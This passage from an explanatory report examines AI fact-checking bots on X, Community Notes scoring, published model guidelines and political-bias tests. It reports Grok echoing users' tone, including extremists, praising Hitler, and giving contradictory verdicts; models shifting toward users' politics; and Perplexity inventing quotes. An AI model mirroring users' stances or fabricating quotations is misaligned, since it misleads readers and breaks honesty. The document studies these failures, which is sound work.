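> predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system adjusts these numbers until its predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible. If one camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, the viewpoint term explains most of the pattern, so the helpfulness score stays low. If both camps like the note, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so the helpfulness score rises. The system decides whether to display a note mainly on the basis of this score.

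For example, suppose the overall average is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Everyone at +1 rates the first note 1, and everyone at −1 rates it 0. These ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.1 and a note viewpoint of 0.5, because 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. In each group, 80% of raters choose "helpful" for a second note, which fits a helpfulness of 0.4 and a viewpoint of 0.

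Now suppose 90 of the 100 raters are at +1. The first note gets 90% "helpful" ratings and would have passed the old test, while the second gets 80% and would have failed. Under bridging, the second note scores much higher. The real system also limits extreme values and applies further checks. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can test the system. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7% of the note statuses it checked.

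Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested selected notes in surveys of its users. People with different politics found the notes helpful, and those who saw one were less likely to agree with the misleading claims in the post. The effect was about as large as that of journalists' fact-checks in recent studies. On Twitter itself, people who saw a note were less likely to share the post.

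The drawback is that most notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that around 10% are displayed, and that accurate notes on politically sensitive subjects often don't get enough support from both camps. *Community Notes* (2025) cites evidence that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects, but warns that bridging may neglect claims that are verifiable but contentious.

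The system also recognises only some kinds of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings and found that raters differ along at least two lines. One is left against right, and the researchers interpret the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news and official statistics. X's scoring places each rater on a single line, so it can miss agreement between people who trust these institutions and people who don't.

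Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically. X had displayed 71.5% of the notes that divided raters least over institutions, but only 11.7% of the notes that divided them most. Some of the undisplayed notes may have been less helpful. Still, distrust of official sources is a common reason to reject a correction, and the resident in the 20 mph example already thinks the council hides reports.

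An AI explainer can't copy the whole method. X can leave a post without a note if raters don't agree on one, but a user who tags Grok expects a reply.

### Is approval a guide to truth?

People can approve of a false answer and dislike a true one. Suppose injuries in the zone fell, and an AI explainer tells the resident so. This answer scores 0.80 with supporters of the zone and 0.45 with opponents. A vaguer answer, that people dispute the figures, scores 0.62 and 0.60. Both answers are on the Pareto frontier because each scores higher with one side, but the vague answer has the smaller gap. Maximum equal approval would therefore select the vague answer, even though it gives a false impression of balance.

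These scores are invented, but Hall sees the same weakness in ratings of slant. He told Harrison that what users find neutral may differ from what is correct. His essay gives an extreme example of misplaced neutrality from February 2024, when someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed the problem.

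Stray and colleagues anticipated the objection. They designed their test for questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, not factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. But they argue that most real controversies involve values, and suspect most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them.

They also expect maximum equal approval to make answers more accurate, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. An answer that used such an argument would lose approval, and a more honest one would replace it. They say this still needs testing.

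The argument is plausible when one side knows that a claim is false and cares enough to mark the answer down. It doesn't hold for mistakes that both sides share or that nobody notices. People who mark answers down for misleading arguments may also do so for unwelcome facts, as in the example of the vague answer.

PARETO can't show how often each of these happens, because it covers only value-driven issues and measures people's reactions, not accuracy. Participants' ratings of approval, fairness and whether an answer included their own view also rose and fell together. Earlier research on news found the same pattern among ratings that included perceived accuracy. So people's ratings of an answer's accuracy may mostly reflect whether they like it.

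Community Notes provides better evidence for the argument, since the notes that both sides support do seem to inform people. Stray and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper in which Cameron Martel and others argue that political motives help crowdsourced fact-checking. However, some accurate notes fail to appear, so a lack of agreement is a poor sign that something is false.

A developer could avoid part of the problem by removing inaccurate and evasive answers before comparing how much each side approves of the rest. It would still have to choose among the answers that remain. An AI explainer could accurately tell the resident either "No, injuries fell on the streets in the zone" or "Injuries did rise across the city, from 500 to 510, but on the streets in the zone they fell from 60 to 48." The second reply also acknowledges what the resident got right, so opponents of the zone might like it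 better, and supporters would have little reason to object.

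## What rules do AI explainers follow, and how do they perform?

Whether an AI explainer acknowledges what the resident got right depends partly on its developer's rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published theirs. All three ask for factual accuracy and some form of political neutrality, but their rules are less helpful for posts that mix facts and politics.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models, including those in ChatGPT, should behave. The October 2025 version gives separate instructions for factual and moral questions (OpenAI, 2025). If someone asks whether the Earth is flat, a model should use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. If someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.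 Fundamental violations of human rights are an exception, so a model should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

These instructions nearly separate empirical claims from value claims. They are less clear on topics with several competing perspectives. For those, OpenAI told models to make the best case for each view and to give it attention in proportion to both its acceptance and the evidence for it, but didn't explain which should count for more when a popular belief has little evidence.

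One of OpenAI's own examples has a similar problem. A user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The answer OpenAI approves of states that higher taxes can raise significant revenue and that some supporters also think them fairer, while opponents think they could discourage investment and slow growth. How much money a tax raises and how far it discourages investment are empirical questions, and some estimates are better than others, but the answer presents them only as points for one side or the other.

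OpenAI also let developers and users change these defaults, so a company that built an AI explainer on an OpenAI model could give it a political viewpoint. It was stricter about ChatGPT itself, where other companies' customisations were not allowed to introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.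 An explanation of the zone could follow both values by saying how weak one year of figures is as evidence and leaving the decision to residents.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A post that is right about the city and wrong about the zone is a more typical problem for an AI explainer than whether the Earth is flat.

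### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic wants its model Claude to be "even-handed", which it defines as treating opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several ways to achieve this. Claude should be factually accurate on any topic, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and avoid unsolicited political opinions. It should also be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.

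Anthropic asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". This applies the same test, consensus, to facts and values. On an empirical question, the agreement that matters is among people who have studied the evidence, but it is harder to say whose agreement would count on a moral question, where a majority can be wrong.

Anthropic has also trained Claude on short descriptions of its character. In one, Claude is to present objective data without suggesting that people need to change their mindset. That works well for the demand to scrap the zone but less well for the claim that the council hid a report, because correcting the claim does suggest that the person should stop believing it.

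### xAI's changing instructions

xAI has revised its instructions for Grok several times. In May 2025, the company asked the bot for balanced and neutral replies. In early July it added that Grok should look for sources representing all parties whenever a question involved current events, subjective claims or statistics. Grok was also to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

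Requiring claims to be well substantiated is sensible for facts. But the instruction to consult all parties applied to statistics as well as subjective claims. To find out how many people were injured in the zone, Grok would need the injury records, and a quote from each side would add little.

Days later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the language model that had been live for 16 hours. The change had brought back old instructions for Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it echoed the views of the people it was replying to, including extremists.

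Adopting a post's tone is one of the most serious faults in an AI explainer, because the explainer always starts from someone else's post. If a bot adopts the tone of the resident's post, it has begun to agree that drivers are being punished, and it hasn't yet looked at any evidence.

### The US order on neutral AI

Governments have begun to write rules too. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Its two principles roughly follow the line between facts and values. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be nonpartisan, and its developer shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgements.

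The order makes an exception for judgements that the user has prompted or can easily see. This makes sense in a private chat, where someone who asks for a partisan speech knows it will be partisan. But other people also read replies under a post on X, and they may not notice how the question influenced the answer. The order doesn't govern those replies, although a company that sells a model to agencies might use the same one to write them.

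The only "dogma" the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which Democrats mostly support and Republicans mostly oppose. A developer would have to guess what counts as dogma on the right.

### How companies test for bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of whether their models follow these rules. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI put about 500 questions to four of its models. They covered 100 topics, with five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On border policy, for example, the neutral version was about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one began "Our country is being invaded".

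GPT-5 thinking, one of the four models tested, also acted as the judge and scored each answer, including its own, from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist;
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason.

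The second fault is the one that Grok showed in July 2025.

The older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The newer GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking scored about 30% lower. All the models showed little bias when the question was neutral or slightly slanted, but more when it was charged. Charged liberal questions produced the most bias. Biased answers most often gave the model's own opinion, covered one side too heavily or amplified the user's language.

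OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any sign of political bias. This estimate is weak evidence about AI explainers, because most people who use ChatGPT aren't asking about politics. More than a third of exchanges with Grok on X are political, and many begin with an angry post.

OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems find and choose the sources. An AI explainer depends heavily on those systems, and even a perfectly worded answer could mislead if the search returned only sources from the council's opponents. The five faults also don't include factual errors, so a calm, polite answer with the wrong injury figures could score very well.

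Anthropic measured even-handedness with pairs of requests. For example, one request might ask for a persuasive essay for a Democratic health policy, and the other for a Republican one. A model is even-handed if it answers both with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

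Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of cases, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 Maverick in 66%. Test conditions varied between models. For instance, Claude, Grok and Llama ran with standing instructions from their makers, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic found that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. The companies have since released newer models.

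A model can do well on this test by arguing equally hard for whichever side the user asks about. Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views, and the rates were much lower: 46% for Claude Opus 4.1, 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4. Low rates aren't necessarily a fault, since many of the requests were for one-sided writing. But people who read a reply on X see only one of the paired answers. If Grok gives a supporter of the zone a good case for keeping it and an opponent an equally good case for scrapping it, neither reader gets a balanced explanation, even though Grok has treated the two sides evenly.

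The requirement for equally strong evidence also works poorly when one side has stronger evidence. Suppose two evaluations found that 20 mph zones reduce injuries and none found that they increase them. If one user asks for evidence of a reduction and another asks for evidence of an increase, an honest model would give the first user more evidence, and a strict judge could mark it down for that. The test therefore suits disputes about values better than disputes about facts.

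Other AI judges mostly agreed with Claude's scores. GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 94%, while people in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Judges that agree can still miss the same things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a second run on 250 prompts, in which the two judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 had sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

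### Errors of fact

To estimate how often AI explainers are right, which neither company's test measures, Renault and colleagues compared the verdicts of the Grok and Perplexity bots on X with those of human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. They drew the posts from the 1.67 million requests made from February to September 2025, which were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

| Comparison | Agreement |
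|---|---|
| Grok's bot and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's bot and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

The fact-checkers disagreed with one another in more than a third of cases, so no bot could have matched all of them. These figures therefore don't mean that Grok was wrong 45.5% of the time. Some of the fact-checkers' disagreement probably arises because a post can contain several claims. One fact-checker might call the resident's post false because injuries fell in the zone, while another might call it partly true because injuries rose across the city.

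Still, both bots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried through xAI's API did better, and their rate of agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the rate among the fact-checkers. The bot on X may do worse because it has to write a short reply in the middle of a thread. The API versions may also have had more evidence to find, if the researchers queried them after the bot had replied on X.

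Wack and Warren cite different figures for the same study, apparently from another version of it. On 188 posts that three professionals rated, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. That gap is about one point, compared with nine points for the other set of posts, so the gap does not precisely measure how much worse an AI is.

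Wack and Warren also tested Grok's verdicts from January and February 2026. They selected 600 requests, split equally among Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts, and had Perplexity's search model judge each post's central claim. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, which may share sources and mistakes.

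The mixed verdicts are more worrying for balance. Perplexity found the central claim accurate in 100 of the 167 it could resolve. Some of these replies may have confirmed the main point and corrected a detail, which is what a good explanation should do. Others may have made an accurate post look more doubtful than it was. Some probably weren't mixed, because Claude sorted the replies and tended to overuse the "mixed" label.

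AI systems seem to do worst with breaking news and fabricated images. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutrally worded question just before it published each fact-check. Among other mistakes, chatbots said footage from elsewhere came from Iran or Israel, accepted AI-generated political banners as real and called a fake council poster official. The questions were hard because Full Fact picks claims that need checking and the models couldn't yet read its answer. Users on X also often ask before a fact-check is available, since they tend to ask soon after a post appears.

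Demand for fact-checks can also peak when checking is hardest. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that in the first days after the US and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, X set a usage record on 1 March and broke it the next day. X pays some users based on the views, likes and shares their posts get, and critics say this has encouraged people to post fake war footage. Grok then repeated some of the false claims.

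### Different answers to the same question

An AI explainer can also contradict itself. Someone who asks only once won't notice, so researchers have to compare many answers to the same question. The clearest case comes from DFRLab, a research lab that investigates online disinformation. Its June 2025 study, *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June, and used GPT-4.1 to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification. DFRLab doesn't give the version of Grok.

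An AI-generated video presented as footage of a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv got more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and received 312 answers. Grok told some users that strikes had damaged the airport and others that they hadn't, sometimes within the same minute. In some replies it placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, citing text that didn't appear in the video. In 31% of its answers before a Community Note appeared under the post, Grok accepted that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport.

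Giving different people opposite answers is unfair, but readers can't detect this from a single reply. Each side in a thread can cite a verdict in its favor from the same bot, and a user who dislikes the first answer can ask again.

Grok was sometimes consistent. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies about a post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel, and found that Grok always said it couldn't verify this. The post's author had earlier made the same claim as an April Fools' joke.

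DFRLab also found that Grok can make mistakes while citing reliable sources. Another AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after an alleged Iranian strike. Grok cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN and concluded in several replies that the footage looked real. The reports were factual, but a report that missiles hit a city isn't evidence that a particular video shows the strike.

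AI explainers can also disagree with each other. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other false. The remaining third were milder disagreements, such as when only one bot gave a firm verdict. Excluding these, the bots agreed on about 79% of posts, which is close to what Wack and Warren found for Grok's firm verdicts in early 2026. The two studies used different posts and methods, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a large change.

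### One-sided answers

Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. In earlier research, professional fact-checkers and politically mixed groups of ordinary people found the same difference, so it isn't enough to show that the bots are biased. A bot that corrected both parties at the same rate, regardless of what their supporters posted, would have to get some facts wrong.

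The totals also depend on which posts people ask about. Renault and colleagues found that both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, so users would see more corrections of Republicans even if both parties' posts were equally accurate. To tell whether a bot favours one side, researchers would need to compare how it treats similar claims from both sides when the evidence is similar. Anthropic's paired requests make a similar comparison for essays and opinions, but the published tests don't make it for replies to real posts.

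A fact-checker might find no error in a reply that told the resident only that injuries rose across the city. A judge using OpenAI's category of one-sided coverage would in principle catch the omission, if the judge knew about the figures for the zone. An AI judge that sees only the question and the answer can more easily notice that one side's arguments are missing than that a statistic is missing.

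### What the answers do to readers

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

When the researchers named the bot, however, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to checks from Grok but not to those from Perplexity. On X, people who asked Grok for checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Some people may have been reacting to Grok's owner, Elon Musk, or to its reputation, but the experiment doesn't show why the parties reacted differently.

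Grok's name appears on every reply it posts on X, so the result with the name shown is more realistic. It means careful wording can't fully make up for distrust of the company that runs the bot. It also makes neutrality harder to judge from readers' reactions, because people may rate the same sentence differently depending on whose name is on it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Many of Grok's better answers rely on work people have already done. In the airport video case, Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute of the note's first appearance in a screenshot. It used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, and its accuracy improved, although some replies still called the footage real. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined a year of Grok replies that mentioned the fact-checking organisation Factnameh. Grok sometimes missed manipulated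 material about the 2026 war, but at other times it answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers.

A larger study supports the idea that good sources matter. DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated over 18 years, as Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports. The models had to predict which of six labels PolitiFact had chosen, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They did poorly on their own and better with curated evidence. Having six labels makes the test demanding, because a model can correctly judge that a claim is wrong and still pick the label next to the right one. The study didn't include Grok.

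New and local claims are the least likely to have curated evidence. No fact-checker has written about the invented council's speed limit, so an AI explainer would have to work directly from the injury figures.

The existing evidence is also lopsided, because people who check claims mostly look for false ones. Wack and Warren cite research in which True and Mostly True verdicts made up only 11% of articles from PolitiFact and 29% from Snopes, both fact-checking sites. On Community Notes, volunteers can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X never displays it under the post. X temporarily stopped assigning statuses to such notes in March 2022, after raters often objected that the post didn't need a note. It later began rating them again, but they still can't earn the "helpful" status that a note needs to appear.

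Users often doubt posts that are true. In Wack and Warren's data, when Grok gave a firm verdict, it called 51.4% of the questioned posts true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts that users asked Grok about, but Community Notes can't display such notes. An AI explainer can tell people that an accurate post is accurate. It should treat a displayed note as evidence against a post but give little weight to the absence of one, since most posts never get a note.

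AI systems now also write some of the notes. In a three-month field test, whose summary Human Progress reproduces, researchers ran an AI note writer on X. The system handled text, images and video, searched the web and X, and drafted each note in several steps. Unlike a Grok reply, an AI-written note appears under a post only if human raters approve it. According to Indicator, AI writers produced about 11% of the notes that reached "helpful" status in December 2025 and about 18% in the first weeks of January 2026.

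Their growing share partly reflects a decline in human work. Indicator also reports on a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, new notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Three months is a short period to project from, and other changes at X may have played a part. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes, but they couldn't establish from their data that Grok caused it. If it did, Grok is drawing volunteers away from Community Notes, whose notes made Grok's answers about the airport video more accurate.

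## What should a fair explanation say about each kind of claim?

The AI companies' rules give little help with a post that makes several kinds of claim. A broadcaster and a company that tests AI models have each written more specific rules.

### Two existing sets of rules

PBS's *Fairness to 'Both Sides' Should Not Lead to False Equivalence*, a guide for producers at the American public broadcaster, says the right balance depends on a story's subject. If a new sculpture in a park annoys some residents, the audience should hear from people who like it and people who don't, because taste has no right answer. If a story about a coastal clean-up covers the effects of climate change, producers don't have to give equal coverage to people who deny it. When evidence supports one statement but not another, producers should tell the audience which one it supports.

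Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, start from the user's request instead. They work at Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The senior experts they interviewed settled on a flowchart, in which a judge first decides what type of prompt the user wrote and then applies the rules for that type. Purely factual questions are one type. The others include these:

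| Type of prompt | What a neutral answer does |
|---|---|
| Asks for one side's argument | Makes that argument. Refusing is a failure of neutrality. |
| Contains a false premise or insulting wording | Corrects the premise without overcorrecting. |
| Asks what people should do | Presents the positions in a balanced way, without steering. |
| Is open-ended | Calls the issue nuanced only if it really is complex. |

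Each rule has a name, examples of answers that pass and fail, and a substitution or removal test to help judges reach the same result. In a substitution test, a judge might swap the two parties in a sentence and ask whether it still looks fair. In a removal test, the judge might delete a phrase such as "so-called" and ask whether the reader has lost any information. The rules also cover two subtler faults, which are uneven attribution, where an answer reports one side's statements more sceptically than the other's, and false equivalence between claims with strong and weak evidence.

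Two experts independently applied the rules to about 160 answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.72, above the team's minimum of 0.67. They agreed less about which way the failing answers leaned (0.65). Goldfarb and colleagues don't claim that their definition of neutrality is the only or best one, and they leave open whether another panel would have reached different verdicts.

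PBS and Forum AI both reject false equivalence, but they would treat a one-sided request differently. If a user asks for the best argument for scrapping the 20 mph zone, an answer that gives only that argument passes Forum AI's test. PBS would expect a programme on the same subject to include the other side. For a public reply on X, the PBS approach is safer, because the person who asked isn't the only reader.

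Both approaches are also too coarse for a contested post. Forum AI would probably treat a question about the 20 mph post as a single loaded prompt, but the post contains at least six claims. An AI explainer needs a standard for each kind of claim.

### When the evidence has settled a claim

The explanation should state the finding first and then describe any dissent accurately. Under Gerken's revised principles, reporters should do much the same. In several experiments, telling readers which view the evidence supports corrected their impressions of what experts think.

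An explanation should say who disagrees and why, so that readers can tell whether the dissenters are a few specialists with contrary data or a campaign group with none. Evan Smith, who helped revise PBS's standards, thinks a producer may acknowledge a smaller group that disagrees but needn't do more. An AI explainer usually has to do more, because the user has asked about the dissenting claim. It should say what is wrong with the claim and what is right, such as the citywide rise in injuries.

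A finding can mislead without its context. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a guide from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, describes a ChatGPT answer about extreme weather in 2024, which stated that researchers had analysed 219 events and climate change had intensified 25 of them. Only 29 of the events had enough data to judge, so the relevant share was 25 of 29 (86%), not 25 of 219 (11%).

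The drawback of this standard is that firm statements will sometimes be wrong, and some readers will find them partisan even when they are right. Andrew Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that people might see bias in the tone of "I'll just tell you facts".

### When the evidence is still unsettled

Here the explanation should give the range of evidence, which way it leans and what would decide the question. For example, in September 2023 the Welsh Government made 20 mph the default limit on restricted roads, which are mostly residential or busy pedestrian streets. In *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*, Browning (2026) reports 378 casualties on 20 mph and 30 mph roads between April and June 2026, down from 584 in the same months of 2023.

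The official comparison combines the two limits because the length of road with a 20 mph limit grew from about 870 km to 13,000 km. Casualties on 20 mph roads alone could have gone up even if every street had become safer.

The fall was also larger than elsewhere in Great Britain. According to *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), by Senedd Research at the Welsh Parliament, casualties on these roads fell by 23.8% in Wales between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, compared with a 5.2% fall in England and a 3.1% rise in Scotland.

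This favours the view that the limit prevented injuries, but it doesn't show how many. The British statistics regulator, OSR (2026), recommends comparing three years of collisions before the change with three years after it. It also tells readers to be sceptical of very confident statements about cause, and points out that there are no official figures for traffic on roads with different limits. Injuries might also have fallen because people drove less on these roads.

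The Welsh Government (2026) said in reply to an information request that an independent evaluator would assess the available traffic data in the stage of the evaluation starting in October 2026. The final evaluation is due in 2029. An AI explainer could summarize the evidence this way: "Injuries on the affected roads have fallen by about a third, and early figures show a bigger fall than in England or Scotland, which suggests the limit helped. Traffic data and an evaluation due in 2029 should show how much it helped."

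A reader of those sentences can act on the current evidence without mistaking it for proof. But an explainer can also call a question "unsettled" to avoid unwelcome findings. Naming the missing evidence makes this harder, because an explainer that can't identify what would change the answer has little reason to call the question open.

### Value claims

For a value claim, the explanation should give each main side's strongest case, say who makes it, and let the reader decide. Evidence alone can't settle such a claim, and the people who have to live with the decision should be free to weigh it themselves. In Stray and colleagues' survey, people on both sides tended to approve of answers that gave each side's case.

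A case is strong if its supporters would recognise it and it relies on nothing false. *20mph and all that* (Davies, 2026) makes one for the Welsh 20mph limit. Davies, a Labour politician who campaigned for the limit, admits that it "remains widely disliked" but writes that it is saving lives every day. An AI explainer could attribute to Davies the view that preventing deaths justifies an unpopular rule. Whether the limit does prevent deaths is an empirical question, so the explainer should check that claim and not simply report it as Davies's opinion.

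Attributing claims also risks misquoting people. *Fair or Framed?* tested seven AI models that wrote news articles from people's statements. In 33% to 38% of quotations, the models changed a supporter's words to express the opposite view, despite being told not to distort them. Yezza and colleagues describe an answer in which Perplexity invented quotes from a trade union and a city council. A short paraphrase with a link is safer than a quotation.

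The explainer must also decide which positions to include. Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 2, 2018–19* quotes the code of the Australian broadcaster ABC, which calls for "a balance that follows the weight of evidence" and for opportunities over time for "principal relevant perspectives". The first phrase suits empirical questions, where the explainer should choose positions by the evidence for them, however many people hold them. The second suits questions of value, where the explainer should include positions that many of the affected people hold, and look out for small groups that would bear much of the burden, such as delivery drivers or children who walk to school. If there is room for one more sentence, a third option, such as keeping the limit only near schools, is more useful than another argument for scrapping it everywhere.

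A reply that follows this standard may seem evasive to someone who wanted an opinion. Developers may also find it easier to avoid politics altogether. The Fairness Doctrine, an American rule from 1949, required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* notes that many people believe the rule led broadcasters to avoid those issues instead.

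### Mixed claims and accusations

When a claim mixes fact and value, an AI explainer should separate the two, check the factual part and treat the rest as a value claim. Otherwise, readers may think a demand is proven because the factual part is true, or dismiss a reasonable demand because the factual part is false.

Peters (2026), in *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped*, reports that Reform Wales called for an end to the limit after 1,361 people were killed or seriously injured in 2025. That national total includes faster roads, where the default limit didn't apply. Senedd Research found that one police force had switched in 2023 to a new recording system that tends to class more injuries as serious. An explainer should point out both problems with the figure and still present the demand as a legitimate position.

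Supporters' claims need the same scrutiny. In the Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, the deputy transport minister, Mark Hooper, says the latest figures are more evidence that the limit is making roads safer. That is a claim about cause, so the warning about missing traffic data applies to it too.

When a claim is split, the rewritten version may lose something its author meant, as with "punished". The factual part is easier to check where somebody has measured it. Transport for Wales' *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (2025), for instance, covers journey times as well as speeds.

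An explanation should word its finding more carefully when an accusation comes without evidence, for example, "I found no evidence that the council hid a report." The Conversation's *ABC chief is right* describes a principle from law and journalism that graver allegations need stronger evidence, and adds that the accused should have a chance to reply. An AI explainer should therefore look for a published response.

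An unsupported claim can still be true, since some true accusations begin with very little public evidence. Yezza and colleagues give an example of an AI treating an unsupported claim as false. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and wrongly concluded that the broadcaster had said he didn't make one.

### Even wording

"The council says injuries fell, but critics claim they rose" makes the critics sound less honest than the council, although each statement is true of a different area. Using "say" for both avoids this. Goldfarb and colleagues warn about this kind of uneven attribution. A substitution test would catch it, because swapping the verbs would make the council sound less honest instead.

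Attributing a finding can also weaken it. "The council says injuries fell in the zone" makes a count sound like one party's opinion. The opposite mistake is to present an opinion as fact, as Copilot did when it repeated the White House's explanation of its tariffs without attributing it. An explainer should state established findings directly and attribute opinions.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that word order also affects the impression a reader gets. "The evidence is limited, but injuries fell" is more encouraging than "Injuries fell, but the evidence is limited". Either is acceptable once, but an explainer that always put the doubt last for one party's policies would be biased, and nobody could tell from a single reply.

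Phan and colleagues therefore compared answers to matched prompts about left-wing and right-wing subjects. They scored how evenly each model used rhetoric and how directly it helped. They needed both scores because a model that hedges every answer can look even without being helpful. Grok 4.1 Fast did best of the existing models, with 47.4% for evenness and 87.6% for helpfulness, while Grok 4.3 scored only 25.2% and 71.5%. Another AI model did the scoring, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

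### The same answer for everyone

A supporter and an opponent who ask about the same post should get the same findings and the same account of the disagreement. Otherwise, the AI will give people in the same thread different facts to argue from.

Current models often fail to do this. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten political topics. It compared pairs of questions that differed only in their contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change in wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. The models also moved towards the user's politics when a short biography identified the user as liberal or conservative.

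The language of a question can have a similar effect. *Same question, different history* (2026) examined 75,896 answers from 11 models about disputes over who deserves credit. Only 4.6% of answers left out every rival claim, but the language of the question affected which claim the model put forward.

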